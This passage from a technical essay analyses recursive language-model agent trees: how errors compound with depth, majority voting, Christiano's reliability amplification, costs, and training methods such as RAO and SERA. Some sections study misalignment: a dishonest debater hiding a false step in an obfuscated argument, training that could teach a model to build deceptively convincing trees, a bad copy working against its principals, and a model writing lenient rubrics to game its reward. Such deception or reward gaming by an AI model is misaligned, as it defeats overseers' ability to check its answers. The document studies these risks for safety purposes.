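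Some systems avoid depending on any particular agent. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents publish what they find in a shared store, and nobody assigns them jobs. Seven working agents scored 19.4% with or without an eighth that returned only error messages. A parent in a tree usually needs a reply from each helper, so it can't ignore a failed one as easily. An eighth agent that published plausible but false findings would have been a harder test.

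### Taking a vote at every node

A system can run each node three times and pass on the majority answer. The node is then wrong only if at least two runs are wrong, which has probability 3e² − 2e³. For e = 1%, this is about 0.03%. The depth-4 tree is then right about 90% of the time instead of 3%, but it needs three times as many calls.

The vote has to happen at each node, before the answer moves up. If a system instead ran three complete depth-4 trees and voted only on their final answers, each tree would be right 3% of the time, and at least two would be right only 0.3% of the time. Voting on final answers helps only when a single tree is right more often than not, or at least when the trees' wrong answers rarely match.

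The three runs at a node also need to work from the same sub-questions. If they split the question differently, the system must either vote on the split as well or give each run its own helpers, which triples the number of runs again at every level.

The 90% figure holds only if the three runs' errors are independent. If one in ten of a node's errors has a cause that affects all three runs, such as an ambiguous question, the depth-4 tree is right only 65% of the time, and more votes could not raise this above 71%. In the catering example, three copies of Saturday's lunch leaf would have agreed on £400, because none of them had the information about the nuts. Voting can even increase errors. If each run independently has a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer, a majority of three gives that answer 65% of the time.

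### Broken code and answers in the wrong form

Zhang and colleagues blame syntax errors for Qwen3-Coder's decline at greater depth. These are mistakes, such as a missing bracket, that prevent code from running. If a helper's code fails, the helper may return a failed output instead of an answer, and its parent has to work with that output.

The evidence is a count of runs with at least one syntax error. Qwen3-Coder had many more of these than GPT-5, even among runs that ended with the right answer. The count confirms that Qwen3-Coder often writes faulty code. But it covers only depth-1 runs, in which the helpers write no code, so it doesn't measure how often a helper's syntax error spoiled its parent's answer. Syntax errors are also unusually easy to catch, because Python reports them immediately and the model can try again, as it must have done in many of the correct runs. Syntax errors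 could account for Qwen3-Coder's lower scores on CodeQA and OOLONG, but not for its large gain on BrowseComp-Plus.

A failed reply is more dangerous when the parent's code accepts it without raising an error. In the run with 3,182 questions, the code searched each reply for the two category names and added to the matching count. If a helper had returned an error message, neither count would have changed, and the root would have received no warning.

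The root can also go wrong after its helpers have succeeded. To finish, an RLM's root must mark its answer either as text or as the name of a variable. In Qwen3-Coder runs that Zhang and colleagues collected as training data, the model misused the text marker in 16% of turns and the variable marker in 13%. Some models returned their plan as the final answer. In the OOLONG-Pairs run that produced 8,515 pairs, Qwen3-Coder had the complete list in a variable, and the list was correct if the helpers had classified the questions correctly. The model tried to return the variable, but the scaffold did not accept it. It then repeated the work five times and finally wrote out a different answer, which was wrong.

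Wang found similar failures with Kimi K2. One OOLONG question required a reply in the form "Answer: number". After 20 minutes, Kimi K2 returned a few lines of Python that set a count to 5 and would have printed the answer if run. Wang reports that this happened frequently at both depth 1 and depth 2, so it can happen without a second level of recursion. These were final outputs, but a helper in a deeper tree could make the same mistake. A parent model that reads the reply might find the 5, whereas a loop that adds up numbers would fail or skip the reply.

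A formatting mismatch can also make every run fail. At first, all of Kimi K2's RLM runs failed because the model wrapped its reasoning in tags that the scaffold didn't expect. Wang fixed this by removing the tags before the scaffold read the reply. Until then, taking a vote among copies of the model wouldn't have helped, because they all had the same problem.

### Christiano's reliability amplification

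In 2016, Christiano discussed the growth of errors as a problem for iterated amplification. If a combination uses ten decisions and each has a 1% chance of being bad, the combination is bad almost 10% of the time. The next round builds on that combination, so after several rounds failure could become almost certain, even if the first model was extremely reliable.

He proposed to alternate such rounds with "reliability amplification", a step that makes a mostly reliable model more reliable. Three copies of the model discuss the question and each proposes an action. Each copy then approves as many of the proposals as it likes, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. If each copy has probability ε of being bad, the chance of two bad copies is about 3ε². The difficult case is a single bad copy, which has a probability of about 3ε. Picking a proposal at random would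 then select the bad one a third of the time, and the failure rate would be ε again. The good copies therefore have to recognise good proposals at least somewhat better than chance.

Christiano argued that the two steps together can improve both ability and reliability if the initial error is small enough. To see how small in a simple case, suppose distillation adds no errors and each round takes a majority vote among three answers. Each answer combines five runs of the current model and is right only if all five runs are right.

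| Initial error | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.35% | 0.09% |
| 2% | 2.6% | 4.2% | 9.6% |

The threshold is about 1.5%. Below it, the vote removes more errors than the combination adds, so the model becomes more reliable with every round.

Christiano also explained why this is harder than ordinary redundant computing, where all the working machines give the same result. If a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies choose among them at random, the good copies may never agree. In that case, no vote can bring the error below 1%. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the others might also persuade them to accept its proposal. And copies that spend time debating proposals have less time to think of good ones.

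Christiano worried mainly about a copy that works against the people it should help, and less about honest mistakes. He also assumed that a good copy is good on every question, and treated questions that nearly always make the model fail as a separate problem, which he called security amplification. Experiments on wrong answers can therefore test only part of his proposal.

### A million steps without a mistake

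The best evidence that voting can control errors comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

Their system, MAKER, uses a separate call for every move. Each call to gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small model, receives a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. It returns the next move and the new position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one possible wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

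1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

For short replies, the model's error rate was around one in 1,000. At that rate, a system without voting would have practically no chance of making a million moves without an error. Requiring a lead of two votes before accepting an answer raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and MAKER made every move correctly.

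MAKER also discards replies that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because either can be a sign that the model has become confused. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. This filter mattered most for errors that several calls shared. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million moves. Without the filter, this happened considerably more often, and the filter removed some of these cases. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

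A strict filter would not suit every system, though. It would have discarded all of Kimi K2's replies, right or wrong, before Wang removed the tags from them.

MAKER supports Christiano's basic idea, since a model with a noticeable error rate completed a very long computation without a mistake. But it does not test HCH, because an ordinary program made the calls one after another, so the recursion depth was 0. The researchers also supplied the strategy, which left exactly one right move at each step, and no call had to decide how to split the task.

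Meyerson and colleagues have started work on a version that does recurse. Some agents propose ways to split a task into two simpler ones, others vote on the proposals, and solver agents handle the smallest pieces. Another vote decides how to combine the results. Early tests on multiplying large numbers were promising. This is much closer to HCH because agents vote on the decomposition itself, but arithmetic answers are still easy to compare.

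### Which answers can be put to a vote

Voting is easiest when the answer is short and has only one correct form, such as a number, a category or a move in a puzzle. The right answer must also be more common than any particular wrong one, which is why MAKER's steps are so small. If each call made 100 moves with a 1% error rate per move, only 37% of replies would contain no errors. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the expected cost of a reliable result grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

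Summaries, plans and decompositions usually have many acceptable versions, and two good ones may share hardly any sentences. A system can use a model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, or which of several is best. That model can also be wrong, and it may make the same mistakes as the models whose answers it judges.

Some long answers are easy to check even though they are hard to compare. If tests can reliably show whether a program works, only one of three attempts has to succeed. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of failing, all three will fail once in a million cases. Delegating programming within a tree is therefore safer than delegating, say, a judgement about which of two policies is wiser.

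### What multi-agent experiments measured

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs on six benchmarks, giving each design the same amount of computation. In the "centralized" design, a lead agent hands out work and checks the results, which makes it a tree of depth 1. In the "independent" design, agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.

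Kim and colleagues report error amplification factors of 17.2 for the independent design and 4.4 for the centralized one. They estimated these from the tokens in each run's log, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites both factors next to its theorem on failure rates, but they are not ratios of failure rates. The single agent failed 53% of tasks, so even a system that failed every task would have failed only 1.9 times as often. The independent design failed 63%, about 1.2 times as many, and the centralized design failed 54%, almost the same as the single agent. The amplification factor did not significantly predict success once other measures of coordination were taken into account.

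Kim and colleagues also counted factual errors. The designs in which agents check each other's work made 22.7% fewer than a single agent, and the independent design made 4.6% more. The researchers did not measure how often a parent catches a helper's mistake. If parents caught 22.7% of mistakes, a depth-4 tree with four helpers per parent and e = 1% would be right 28% of the time, compared with 3% if they caught none. A tree that deep would still need voting or better checks.

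The centralized design made fewer factual errors, but this did not raise its average success rate, and its results varied widely between tasks. It scored 81% higher than the single agent on financial analysis, where agents can study separate sources at the same time, and 50% lower on a planning game in which each step depends on the one before.

### Arguments whose faulty step nobody can find

Voting and checking work only if some node can recognise a wrong step. Beth Barnes and Christiano found that when people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a false answer in which neither side could find the mistake. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was false, so some step had to be wrong, but could not say which. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

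For example, suppose a very large number is the product of two different primes, both too large for anyone to find. Quick tests can show that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still argue that it is prime by claiming that it has no prime factor below some number X and none between X and its square root. One of these claims must be false, but nobody can tell which without finding the smaller factor. The debater can split both ranges repeatedly until there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

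With suitably chosen ranges, each claim is almost certainly true on its own. A reasonable node would accept it, and so would every other copy that voted on it. The root would receive 1,024 reasonable replies and conclude that the number is prime. Someone who could completely check ten randomly chosen ranges would find the false claim about 1% of the time. The earlier debate about counting primes avoided this problem because Bob had unlimited computing power and could always pick the half with the mistake.

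Iterated amplification has the same weakness when a decomposition contains questions that the model can't answer. A tree with a bad decomposition and a wrong answer can look just like a sound one until someone checks the whole tree. The people in HCH have no reason to build such a tree on purpose, but training that rewards a model for convincing answers might teach it to do so, because the evaluator can't see the flaw.

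Barnes and Christiano concluded that a large argument is trustworthy only if a random search would expose its flaws. The argument must be either small enough to search or robust enough that it fails only when many of its steps are wrong. In prover–estimator debate, a later protocol that makes progress on this problem, one model breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. A dishonest model then gains almost nothing from hiding a flaw that neither side can find. But an honest model can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates would not overturn the conclusion.

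A long proof in which every step must be right does not meet this condition, for much the same reason that the 341-node tree is right only 3% of the time. A conclusion supported by enough independent evidence can meet it, because a few pieces of that evidence can be wrong without changing the result. Researchers do not yet know how many important questions have arguments of the second kind.

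## What deeper trees cost in calls, money and time

Each node in a tree is a model run that costs money, and in theory the number of runs grows exponentially with depth. Measured costs don't follow that pattern, partly because models rarely build the full tree they are allowed and partly because a few runaway runs can distort an average.

### Counting the calls

If every node above the leaves has b helpers, there are b runs one level below the root, b² at the next level, and b^d at depth d. Including the root, the total is

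N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1).

Each extra level therefore multiplies the total by roughly b. This assumes that every level creates new work, which is not true when a system divides a text of fixed length.

*The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the RLM, called λ-RLM, that works this way. A fixed program splits the text into k pieces and keeps splitting until no piece is longer than a threshold τ. It calls a model on each of the final pieces and, for most kinds of task, combines the answers with ordinary code. A text of n tokens needs a depth d of log_k(n/τ), rounded up, and k^d + 1 calls, including one to identify the type of task.

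Suppose the text has 128,000 tokens and the threshold is 8,000. Splitting in two each time gives a depth of 4, splitting in four gives a depth of 2, and splitting in sixteen gives a depth of 1. All three trees end with 16 pieces and need 17 calls, and their leaves read 128,000 tokens in total. The cost of reading therefore depends on the length of the text and hardly at all on the depth. Copying makes a deep tree expensive. If all 31 nodes of the two-way tree received the whole text, they would read nearly 4 million tokens.

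Combining answers also costs money if a model does it. Roy and colleagues conclude that two-way splits are cheapest, but they minimise an upper limit on the cost that includes an allowance for rounding, not the cost itself. With 16 pieces, two-way splitting takes 15 merges of two answers each, so the merging nodes read 30 answers, while a single sixteen-way merge reads 16. If merging costs are proportional to the number of answers, as Roy and colleagues assume, the shallow tree is cheaper, provided that one node can handle all 16 answers at once.

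### Total work and waiting time

When calls run one after another, the user waits for the combined time of every call in the tree. When siblings run in parallel, the wait depends only on the longest path from the root to a leaf. The table assumes four helpers per parent and ten seconds of work per node.

| Depth | Runs | Wait, one call at a time | Wait, siblings in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50 seconds | 20 seconds |
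| 2 | 21 | 3.5 minutes | 30 seconds |
| 3 | 85 | 14 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 4 | 341 | 57 minutes | 50 seconds |

Running calls in parallel doesn't change the bill. The last column is a best case because a parent that needs every reply has to wait for its slowest helper. If each of 100 helpers has a 1% chance of stalling, there is a 63% chance that at least one will stall. Limits on simultaneous runs also lengthen the wait. If only 20 subagents can run at a time and each takes a minute, the 8,420 in the depth-3 tree described earlier would take about seven hours.

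Zhang and colleagues ran all the calls in their RLM experiments one at a time. They found that these calls took up most of the time in the slowest runs, and they expect parallel calls to make the RLM much faster.

### Measured times and costs

In Wang's reproduction, DeepSeek v3.2 took an average of 3.6 seconds per S-NIAH question with no scaffold, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Kimi K2 averaged 545.5 seconds at depth 2. Wang calls the growth exponential, but DeepSeek's time rose by a factor of about 25 at the first step and about 4 at the second, and exponential growth would keep that factor constant. The first step also added the whole scaffold, with its repeated turns of writing and running code, so the first increase doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

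DeepSeek v3.2 used fewer tokens at depth 2 (20,100) than at depth 1 (25,200) but took almost four times as long. Wang suggests that some runs crashed early because of formatting errors, while others got stuck making small calls in sequence, each of which uses few tokens but adds a wait. This is plausible, but Wang doesn't report how much of the time went to model calls, code or provider delays. Accuracy also fell at depth 2, so the lower token count is not much of an advantage.

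Zhang and colleagues report the average cost per question at each permitted depth. These are their figures in dollars for GPT-5, with GPT-5-mini as the helper:

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| OOLONG | 0.37 | 0.43 | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Cost does not rise steadily with depth in any row of the table. On OOLONG-Pairs, runs with helpers cost about half as much as runs without them, perhaps because GPT-5-mini did work that GPT-5 would otherwise have done at a higher price.

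The $1.10 average on OOLONG has a standard deviation of $3.25. Costs can't be negative, so a deviation three times the average means that a few runs were very expensive. For example, 49 runs at $0.64 and one at $23.85 would produce the same average and deviation. With only 50 questions, the rise from $0.43 to $1.10 could well be chance, and so could the fall to $0.51 at depth 3. The depth-3 figure also needs some caution because the paper reports the same average and deviation ($0.51 ± $0.54) for BrowseComp-Plus at depth 3, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

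Qwen3-Coder's cost on CodeQA rose from $0.18 at depth 0 to $0.92 at depth 1 and $1.88 at depth 2, then dropped to $1.65 at depth 3. Its accuracy fell over the same range of depths.

The number of calls, the money and the time don't grow exponentially with depth, because the depth setting is only a limit. The root call determines how many helpers to start and whether any of them can start their own. A root that gives half the documents to one helper that can start its own may make fewer calls itself than a root that loops over helpers that can't. The input also stays the same size, so an extra level often just divides the same text differently.

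### Runaway runs

Zhang and colleagues found that the median depth-1 RLM run with GPT-5 cost less than the median plain GPT-5 call. The average RLM cost was higher because of a few long runs in which the model struggled to find an answer.

Some models also tend to make far too many calls. To stop Qwen3-Coder making thousands of calls for basic tasks, Zhang and colleagues added a warning with an instruction to put about 200,000 characters into each call. Even so, its successful OOLONG runs averaged about 500 calls. In one run, it wrote a function that made a separate call for every line of the input. The researchers thought it could probably have answered with far fewer.

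Rechecking a finished answer is also expensive. In one run, Qwen3-Coder had a complete list of pairs and then repeated the work five times. The run cost $1.12, close to the model's $1.02 average on OOLONG-Pairs. Zhang and colleagues often saw such repeated checking.

Wang describes a similar run with DeepSeek v3.2 at depth 2. The OOLONG task was to decide whether one category was more common than another. The model wrote out a label for each question, counted the labels and compared the totals. According to Wang, it also kept making new calls to check answers it had already extracted. The run lasted 741.5 seconds but used only 11,715 tokens, so a token limit would probably not have stopped it, though a time limit would have.

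All of this can happen at depth 1, but greater depth can make it much worse. If every parent in a depth-3 tree asked its helpers each sub-question five times, the system would answer each leaf question 125 times.

### Budgets, cheaper models and stored answers

A limit on calls, money or time restricts how much a runaway run can use, but it may also stop a run that needs more than the limit to finish. For example, DSPy's default limit of 50 calls lets a run read about 6 million tokens at 125,000 tokens per call, but the largest BrowseComp-Plus collections are nearly twice that size.

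λ-RLM avoids the problem by calculating the number of calls before it starts. Roy and colleagues tested it with nine models on four tasks. It was 3.3 to 4.1 times faster than the ordinary RLM and scored higher in 29 of 36 comparisons. The price is flexibility. A single model call picks the type of task from a short menu, and the program then follows a fixed plan, so it can't change course if the choice was wrong.

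Using a cheaper model for the leaves can save a lot of money, because most runs are leaves. In a four-way tree of depth 3, 64 of the 85 runs are leaves. If each leaf costs a tenth as much as each of the other runs, the total bill falls by about two thirds. The cheaper model will probably make more mistakes, though, which the parent runs then have to catch.

Storing answers helps when the same question recurs, as in the Turing machine simulation by Yang and colleagues. Each question there concerns one step and at most one tape position, so T steps involve only about T² different questions, but without stored answers the number of calls can grow like 4^T.

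Questions in ordinary language rarely repeat word for word. A system could reuse a stored answer for similar questions, but it might then give the price of lunch with nuts to a helper that asked for lunch without them. A wrong stored answer would also reach every node that requests it.

### A tree of subtasks inside one agent

*Spine* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tree of subtasks but has a single agent work through it. The agent marks the start of each subtask and marks its end with a short result. Before the next model call, the software removes the details of the finished subtask from the context and leaves only the result. Subtasks can contain further subtasks, and the agent can still start separate agents for independent jobs.

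Keeping the work in one context avoids having to brief a new agent and wait for it. In one run of an ordinary recursive system, a parent tried to create 14 child agents and made 12 calls just to wait for them. A single context also makes better use of caching, which lets a provider reuse its computation for the opening part of a request if an earlier request began with the same text. Closing a subtask changes only the end of the context, so the provider can still reuse the rest.

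Xiang and colleagues built this into Codex and tested it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 98 programming milestones in seven repositories.

| | Score | Milestones completed | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Codex | 38.1% | 14 | 1,072 million | $681 |
| Codex with recursive subagents | 42.4% | 17 | 2,140 million | $1,750 |
| Codex with Spine | 42.6% | 19 | 641 million | $461 |

The recursive system made 32,650 model requests, three quarters of them from child agents, while Spine made 8,792 and scored about the same. The extra agents therefore brought little benefit for their price. However, the recursive system had to use a child agent for every subtask, and one that delegated only large or independent subtasks would probably have cost less.

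Xiang and colleagues also limited Spine to one level of subtasks on three of the repositories. Costs rose by 16% to 24% and scores fell, because details from nested work stayed in the context for longer. Nesting was cheap here because it didn't start new model runs. Spine has a recursion depth of 0 however many levels of subtasks it has, unless the agent starts other agents.

On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild whole programs, Spine scored higher than ordinary Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol but cost 5.4% more. An agent that does its own subtasks has to do them one at a time, so it can't save time by running them in parallel, and it can't pass simple ones to a cheaper model. Its context still holds every unfinished task above the current one, which was probably PENCIL's weakness on long Go searches.

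### Paying for the tree once

Iterated amplification was designed to avoid running the whole tree for every question. Christiano and colleagues hoped that a single run of the trained model X would behave like "an exponentially large team" of copies of the expert H. In the permutation task, this would replace 127 runs with one.

Training doesn't run the full tree, because X answers the sub-questions itself. In the toy tasks, this took about twice as much computation per question as training on known answers, and somewhat more training steps. The researchers made training about ten times faster by processing each context once and reusing the result for many questions. Running H's decompositions directly as a recursive program was inefficient on all five tasks.

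The saving depends on how often people use the trained model. If training cost as much as 10 million runs and then saved 126 runs per question, it would pay for itself after about 80,000 questions. Training could be worthwhile for a common type of question, but not for a single job such as migrating one company's software.

The RLM, Claude Code and the other working systems described above run a new tree for every task. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, on successful RLM runs by a larger model. The small model became more than three times faster because it made better decisions and fewer mistakes. But it learned to operate the scaffold rather than to answer without it, so it still makes new calls for each question.

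## Training models to recurse deeper

Most of the models in the depth experiments were not specifically trained to use helpers, so poor results at depth 2 or 3 could come from recursion itself or from lack of training. Experiments in 2026 suggest that training matters a lot. Small models trained to delegate improved far more than models that were only allowed to, and in one crafting game they delegated up to ten levels deep. But that game has a built-in way to split each task and an exact check on every part, which few real tasks have.

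### A reward for every node

Gandhi and colleagues introduced Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO), a form of reinforcement learning, in May 2026. The same model runs at every node, so it has to learn to solve tasks, split them and use what its helpers return. The model decides when to delegate.

Each node receives its own reward. For a node with task X and helpers c₁ to c_k, the reward is

R(X) = s(X) + λ × (s(c₁) + … + s(c_k)) / k.

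Here s is a success score from 0 to 1. It comes from an exact check where one exists, and otherwise from a language-model judge or the result at the root. The second term, scaled by λ, is the delegation bonus, which is zero for a node without helpers.

With λ = 0.4, a node that succeeds gets a reward of 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3 if three of its four helpers also succeed. A node that fails gets 0.4 if all four helpers succeed. A node that succeeds alone gets 1, so the bonus favours delegation even when a node doesn't need it. Gandhi and colleagues used the bonus on only one of their three benchmarks and set λ to 0 on the other two. In the crafting game, they did this because the untrained model already delegated to some extent.

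The bonus depends on the share of helpers that succeed. When the researchers rewarded the number of successful helpers instead, the model started many helpers on easy, unnecessary tasks. Training slowed, and after 40 steps the success rate collapsed.

RAO attempts each root task eight times. It subtracts the average root reward of the other seven attempts from each node's reward, then makes the node's behaviour more likely if the difference is positive. A helper that completes its subtask can therefore be reinforced even if the root fails.

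A tree usually has many leaves but only one root, so the leaves could dominate training. RAO prevents this by giving each depth the same total weight. In a tree with one root, four helpers and sixteen leaves, each level gets a third of the weight, so the root's run gets sixteen times the weight of a single leaf's.

The separate rewards and the depth weights both helped in the crafting game. After 100 training steps on medium tasks, the full method solved 89% of them. The success rate was 75% without the depth weights, 79% when every helper received the root's reward instead of its own, and 61% with neither feature.

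### Results on three benchmarks

In the crafting game TextCraft-Synth, an agent must make a target item from a stock of ingredients. Most recipes need items that have recipes of their own. Recipes are nested 4 to 6 levels deep on medium tasks and 7 to 9 on hard ones. Gandhi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medium tasks only, with a depth limit of 6. The ten-level runs occurred during evaluation, under a higher limit, so the model had learned to delegate in a way that still worked beyond its training depth.

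Oolong-Real tests models on questions about long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, and DeepDive tests them on questions that take a series of web searches to answer. The table compares models trained as single agents with models trained by RAO.

| | Single agent | Recursive agents |
|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, 8,000-token contexts | 24% | 95% |
| Hard tasks only | 0% | 88% |
| TextCraft-Synth, contexts up to 256,000 tokens | 73% | 96% |
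| Hard tasks only | 20% | 88% |
| Oolong-Real, average score out of 1 | 0.203 | 0.320 |
| DeepDive | 24% | 40% |

The best evidence for recursion comes from the hard crafting tasks with large contexts. All of them fit in 256,000 tokens, so the single agent did not fail because it ran out of context. Repeated attempts did not close the gap with the recursive agent either. The single agent solved only 48% of the hard tasks, even when a task counted as solved if any of 25 attempts succeeded.

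The Oolong-Real comparison is less clear. During training, the context window held 32,000 tokens, but the transcripts were at least 55,000 tokens long. The single agent couldn't read a whole transcript, so it learned to search for keywords. It still did this at evaluation, when it had room for 256,000 tokens. With a larger context window in training, it might have learned to read the text. The recursive agents nearly always stopped at depth 1, so their advantage on Oolong-Real isn't evidence that deeper trees help.

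DeepDive's evaluation had only 50 questions. The single agent answered 12 and the recursive agents answered 20. This gap could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.13), although the recursive agents were also ahead during training.

Recursion saved time only when helpers could work in parallel. On hard crafting tasks that both systems solved, the recursive agents took 73 seconds and used 1.2 million tokens, compared with 180 seconds and 8.6 million tokens for the single agent, which had to reread its growing history at every step. On DeepDive, where most searches depend on earlier ones, only 1.6% of delegations ran in parallel, and the recursive agents took 18 times as long as the single agent and used 28 times as many tokens.

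The advantage disappears when tasks are easy. On questions that require finding one email in an inbox, the recursive agents learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up.

The results show that a trained model can use ten levels of recursion, but not that it needs them, because none of these experiments compares agents trained with a depth limit of 1 to agents trained with a higher limit. In the crafting game, for example, a root could instead look up all the recipes itself and delegate the items one by one, starting with the simplest.

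### Writing the criteria before delegating

RAO often gives a helper only a pass or a fail, and where no exact check exists, a judge has to grade every sub-task. It also doesn't directly reward splitting a task well. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to fix these problems with a method called SERA. Before a parent delegates a sub-task, it writes a rubric, a short list of success criteria with weights that add up to 1. The rubric then stays fixed, so the parent can't adjust it to fit the result.

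In the catering example, the rubric for Saturday's lunch might give 0.5 for a dish without nuts, 0.3 for a price that covers 50 guests and 0.2 for naming the dish. A helper that meets only the first two criteria scores 0.8, and one that doesn't finish scores 0. Another run of the same model grades the answer. A parent that leaves the nut restriction out of its brief would probably leave it out of the rubric too, so the rubric doesn't solve the problem of missing context.

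SERA trains three abilities in turn:

- *Solving.* The root's reward comes from the environment's own check, and every other node's reward is its rubric score. Sixteen of every 20 training updates go to this.
- *Splitting.* If the root succeeds, each delegation earns the share of the tree's leaves that lie beneath it. In the multiplication tree, delegating 51 × 5019 would earn 2/3 and delegating 300 × 5019 would earn 1/3. If the root fails, every delegation earns 0.
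- *Writing rubrics.* The system runs the same sub-task eight times, and an outside check labels each attempt as a success or a failure. For each pair of a success i and a failure j, the rubric's penalty is max(0, δ − s_i + s_j), where s is the rubric score. The penalty is zero only if the success scores at least δ more than the failure.

The outside labels matter because the same model writes the rubrics and does the work. If the root's reward also trained the rubrics, the model could learn to write lenient ones.

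Lyu and colleagues tested SERA on TextCraft-Synth and on TextWorld-Sync, a cooking game in which several agents share a kitchen and may have to compete for one knife or stove. They used a 4-billion-parameter model and allowed a depth of 3. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved.

| | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, single agent | 23.1 | 13.0 |
| Untrained, may delegate | 26.4 | 16.8 |
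| Trained single agent (better of two methods) | 33.1 | 39.3 |
| RAO | 68.9 | 51.9 |
| SERA without rubric training or splitting reward | 72.3 | 51.1 |
| SERA without splitting reward | 74.8 | 60.3 |
| SERA | 74.3 | 65.1 |

The first four rows most directly test whether lack of training explains the failures. Permission to delegate added only 3.3 and 3.8 points to the untrained model's scores. Training the single agent added about 10 and 26 points, while training the recursive agent with RAO added about 43 and 35. An untrained model's poor results are therefore weak evidence about what recursion can do. Training may matter less for a stronger model. GPT-5 gained 20 points on OOLONG from one level of helpers without being trained to use the RLM.

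Overall, SERA beat RAO by 5.38 points on TextCraft-Synth and 13.14 on TextWorld-Sync. Training the model to write rubrics added 9.2 points on TextWorld-Sync. On TextCraft-Synth it added 2.6, less than the 3.3 gained by replacing pass-or-fail rewards with untrained rubrics. Lyu and colleagues' conclusion that learning to write rubrics causes the largest gains is therefore true on TextWorld-Sync but not on TextCraft-Synth. Adding rubric training to RAO without using the rubrics to reward solving lowered the TextWorld-Sync score to 45.6%.

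The splitting reward raised success on the hardest TextWorld-Sync tasks from 5.4% to 22.9% but lowered it on medium ones from 92.6% to 85.0%. It made no clear difference on TextCraft-Synth. Counting leaves is a crude measure because a branch gets more credit when its agents split the work into more pieces, even if those pieces are easy.

SERA made 36,000 calls to an outside judge during training on TextWorld-Sync, compared with 148,000 for RAO, but SERA's training took nearly twice as long. After training, the model can also use its rubrics to choose between two attempts at each node. This raised the average from 65.1% to 67.5%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. Choosing between attempts didn't help the untrained model, and on hard tasks neither attempt was good.

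### Learning from isolated contexts

A helper's short context might also make the right method easier to learn. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of learning from the same recursive computations. One model reads the full record of calls and returns as a single text, as in ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning. The recursive model reads only the active node's context. Both learn to predict the same next token.

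Isolation helps little when the test problems resemble the training problems. Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer can read the full record, identify the active part and apply the same rule as the recursive model. The transformer needs only a constant factor more parameters, and the upper bound on the number of training examples it needs also grows by about a constant factor.

The difference appears on unfamiliar problems. Suppose that in every training example, the result of some inner call happens to equal the final answer. A model that reads the full record can learn to copy that result. Copying is simpler than calculating and fits the training data perfectly, but it fails on problems where the inner result and the final answer differ. The recursive model can't learn this shortcut because the inner result is not in its context.

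Yang and colleagues assume that a learner picks the shortest rule that fits its data. They prove that if some rule for the full record is shorter than every rule that uses only the active context, a model that learns the shorter rule will get at least one sub-problem from training right inside the full record and wrong when it appears alone. The recursive model gives the same answer in both cases, but this guarantee covers only sub-problems it met in training.

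They tested the idea with six-layer transformers on expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is reduced to 6, and adding 1 gives 7. The full training records had at most 595 tokens.

| Length of test record, compared with the training limit | Recursive model | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
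| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Random guessing would get a digit right about 10% of the time. The recursive model's accuracy fell on the longest problems because some individual contexts also became longer than any in training. In a second test, the researchers trained on computations up to 10 levels deep and tested on deeper ones, some more than twice as deep. The recursive model stayed accurate, while the other model's accuracy declined steadily.

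The researchers also planted shortcuts. In one test, an inner result matched the answer during training but not afterwards. The recursive model then scored 87.3%, and the model with the full record scored 7.0%. The second model gave the shortcut's answer in 92.7% of cases, so copying explains nearly all its errors.

These results probably also help explain the recursive model's lead on long Go searches, but they depend on two favorable conditions. First, the training data already contain correct decompositions, so neither model has to discover how to split a problem. Second, every active context contains everything needed for the next step. The second condition fails when a brief leaves out the requirement about nuts, and the helper makes an error because it can't see a fact it needs from elsewhere in the tree.

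### Training for the RLM

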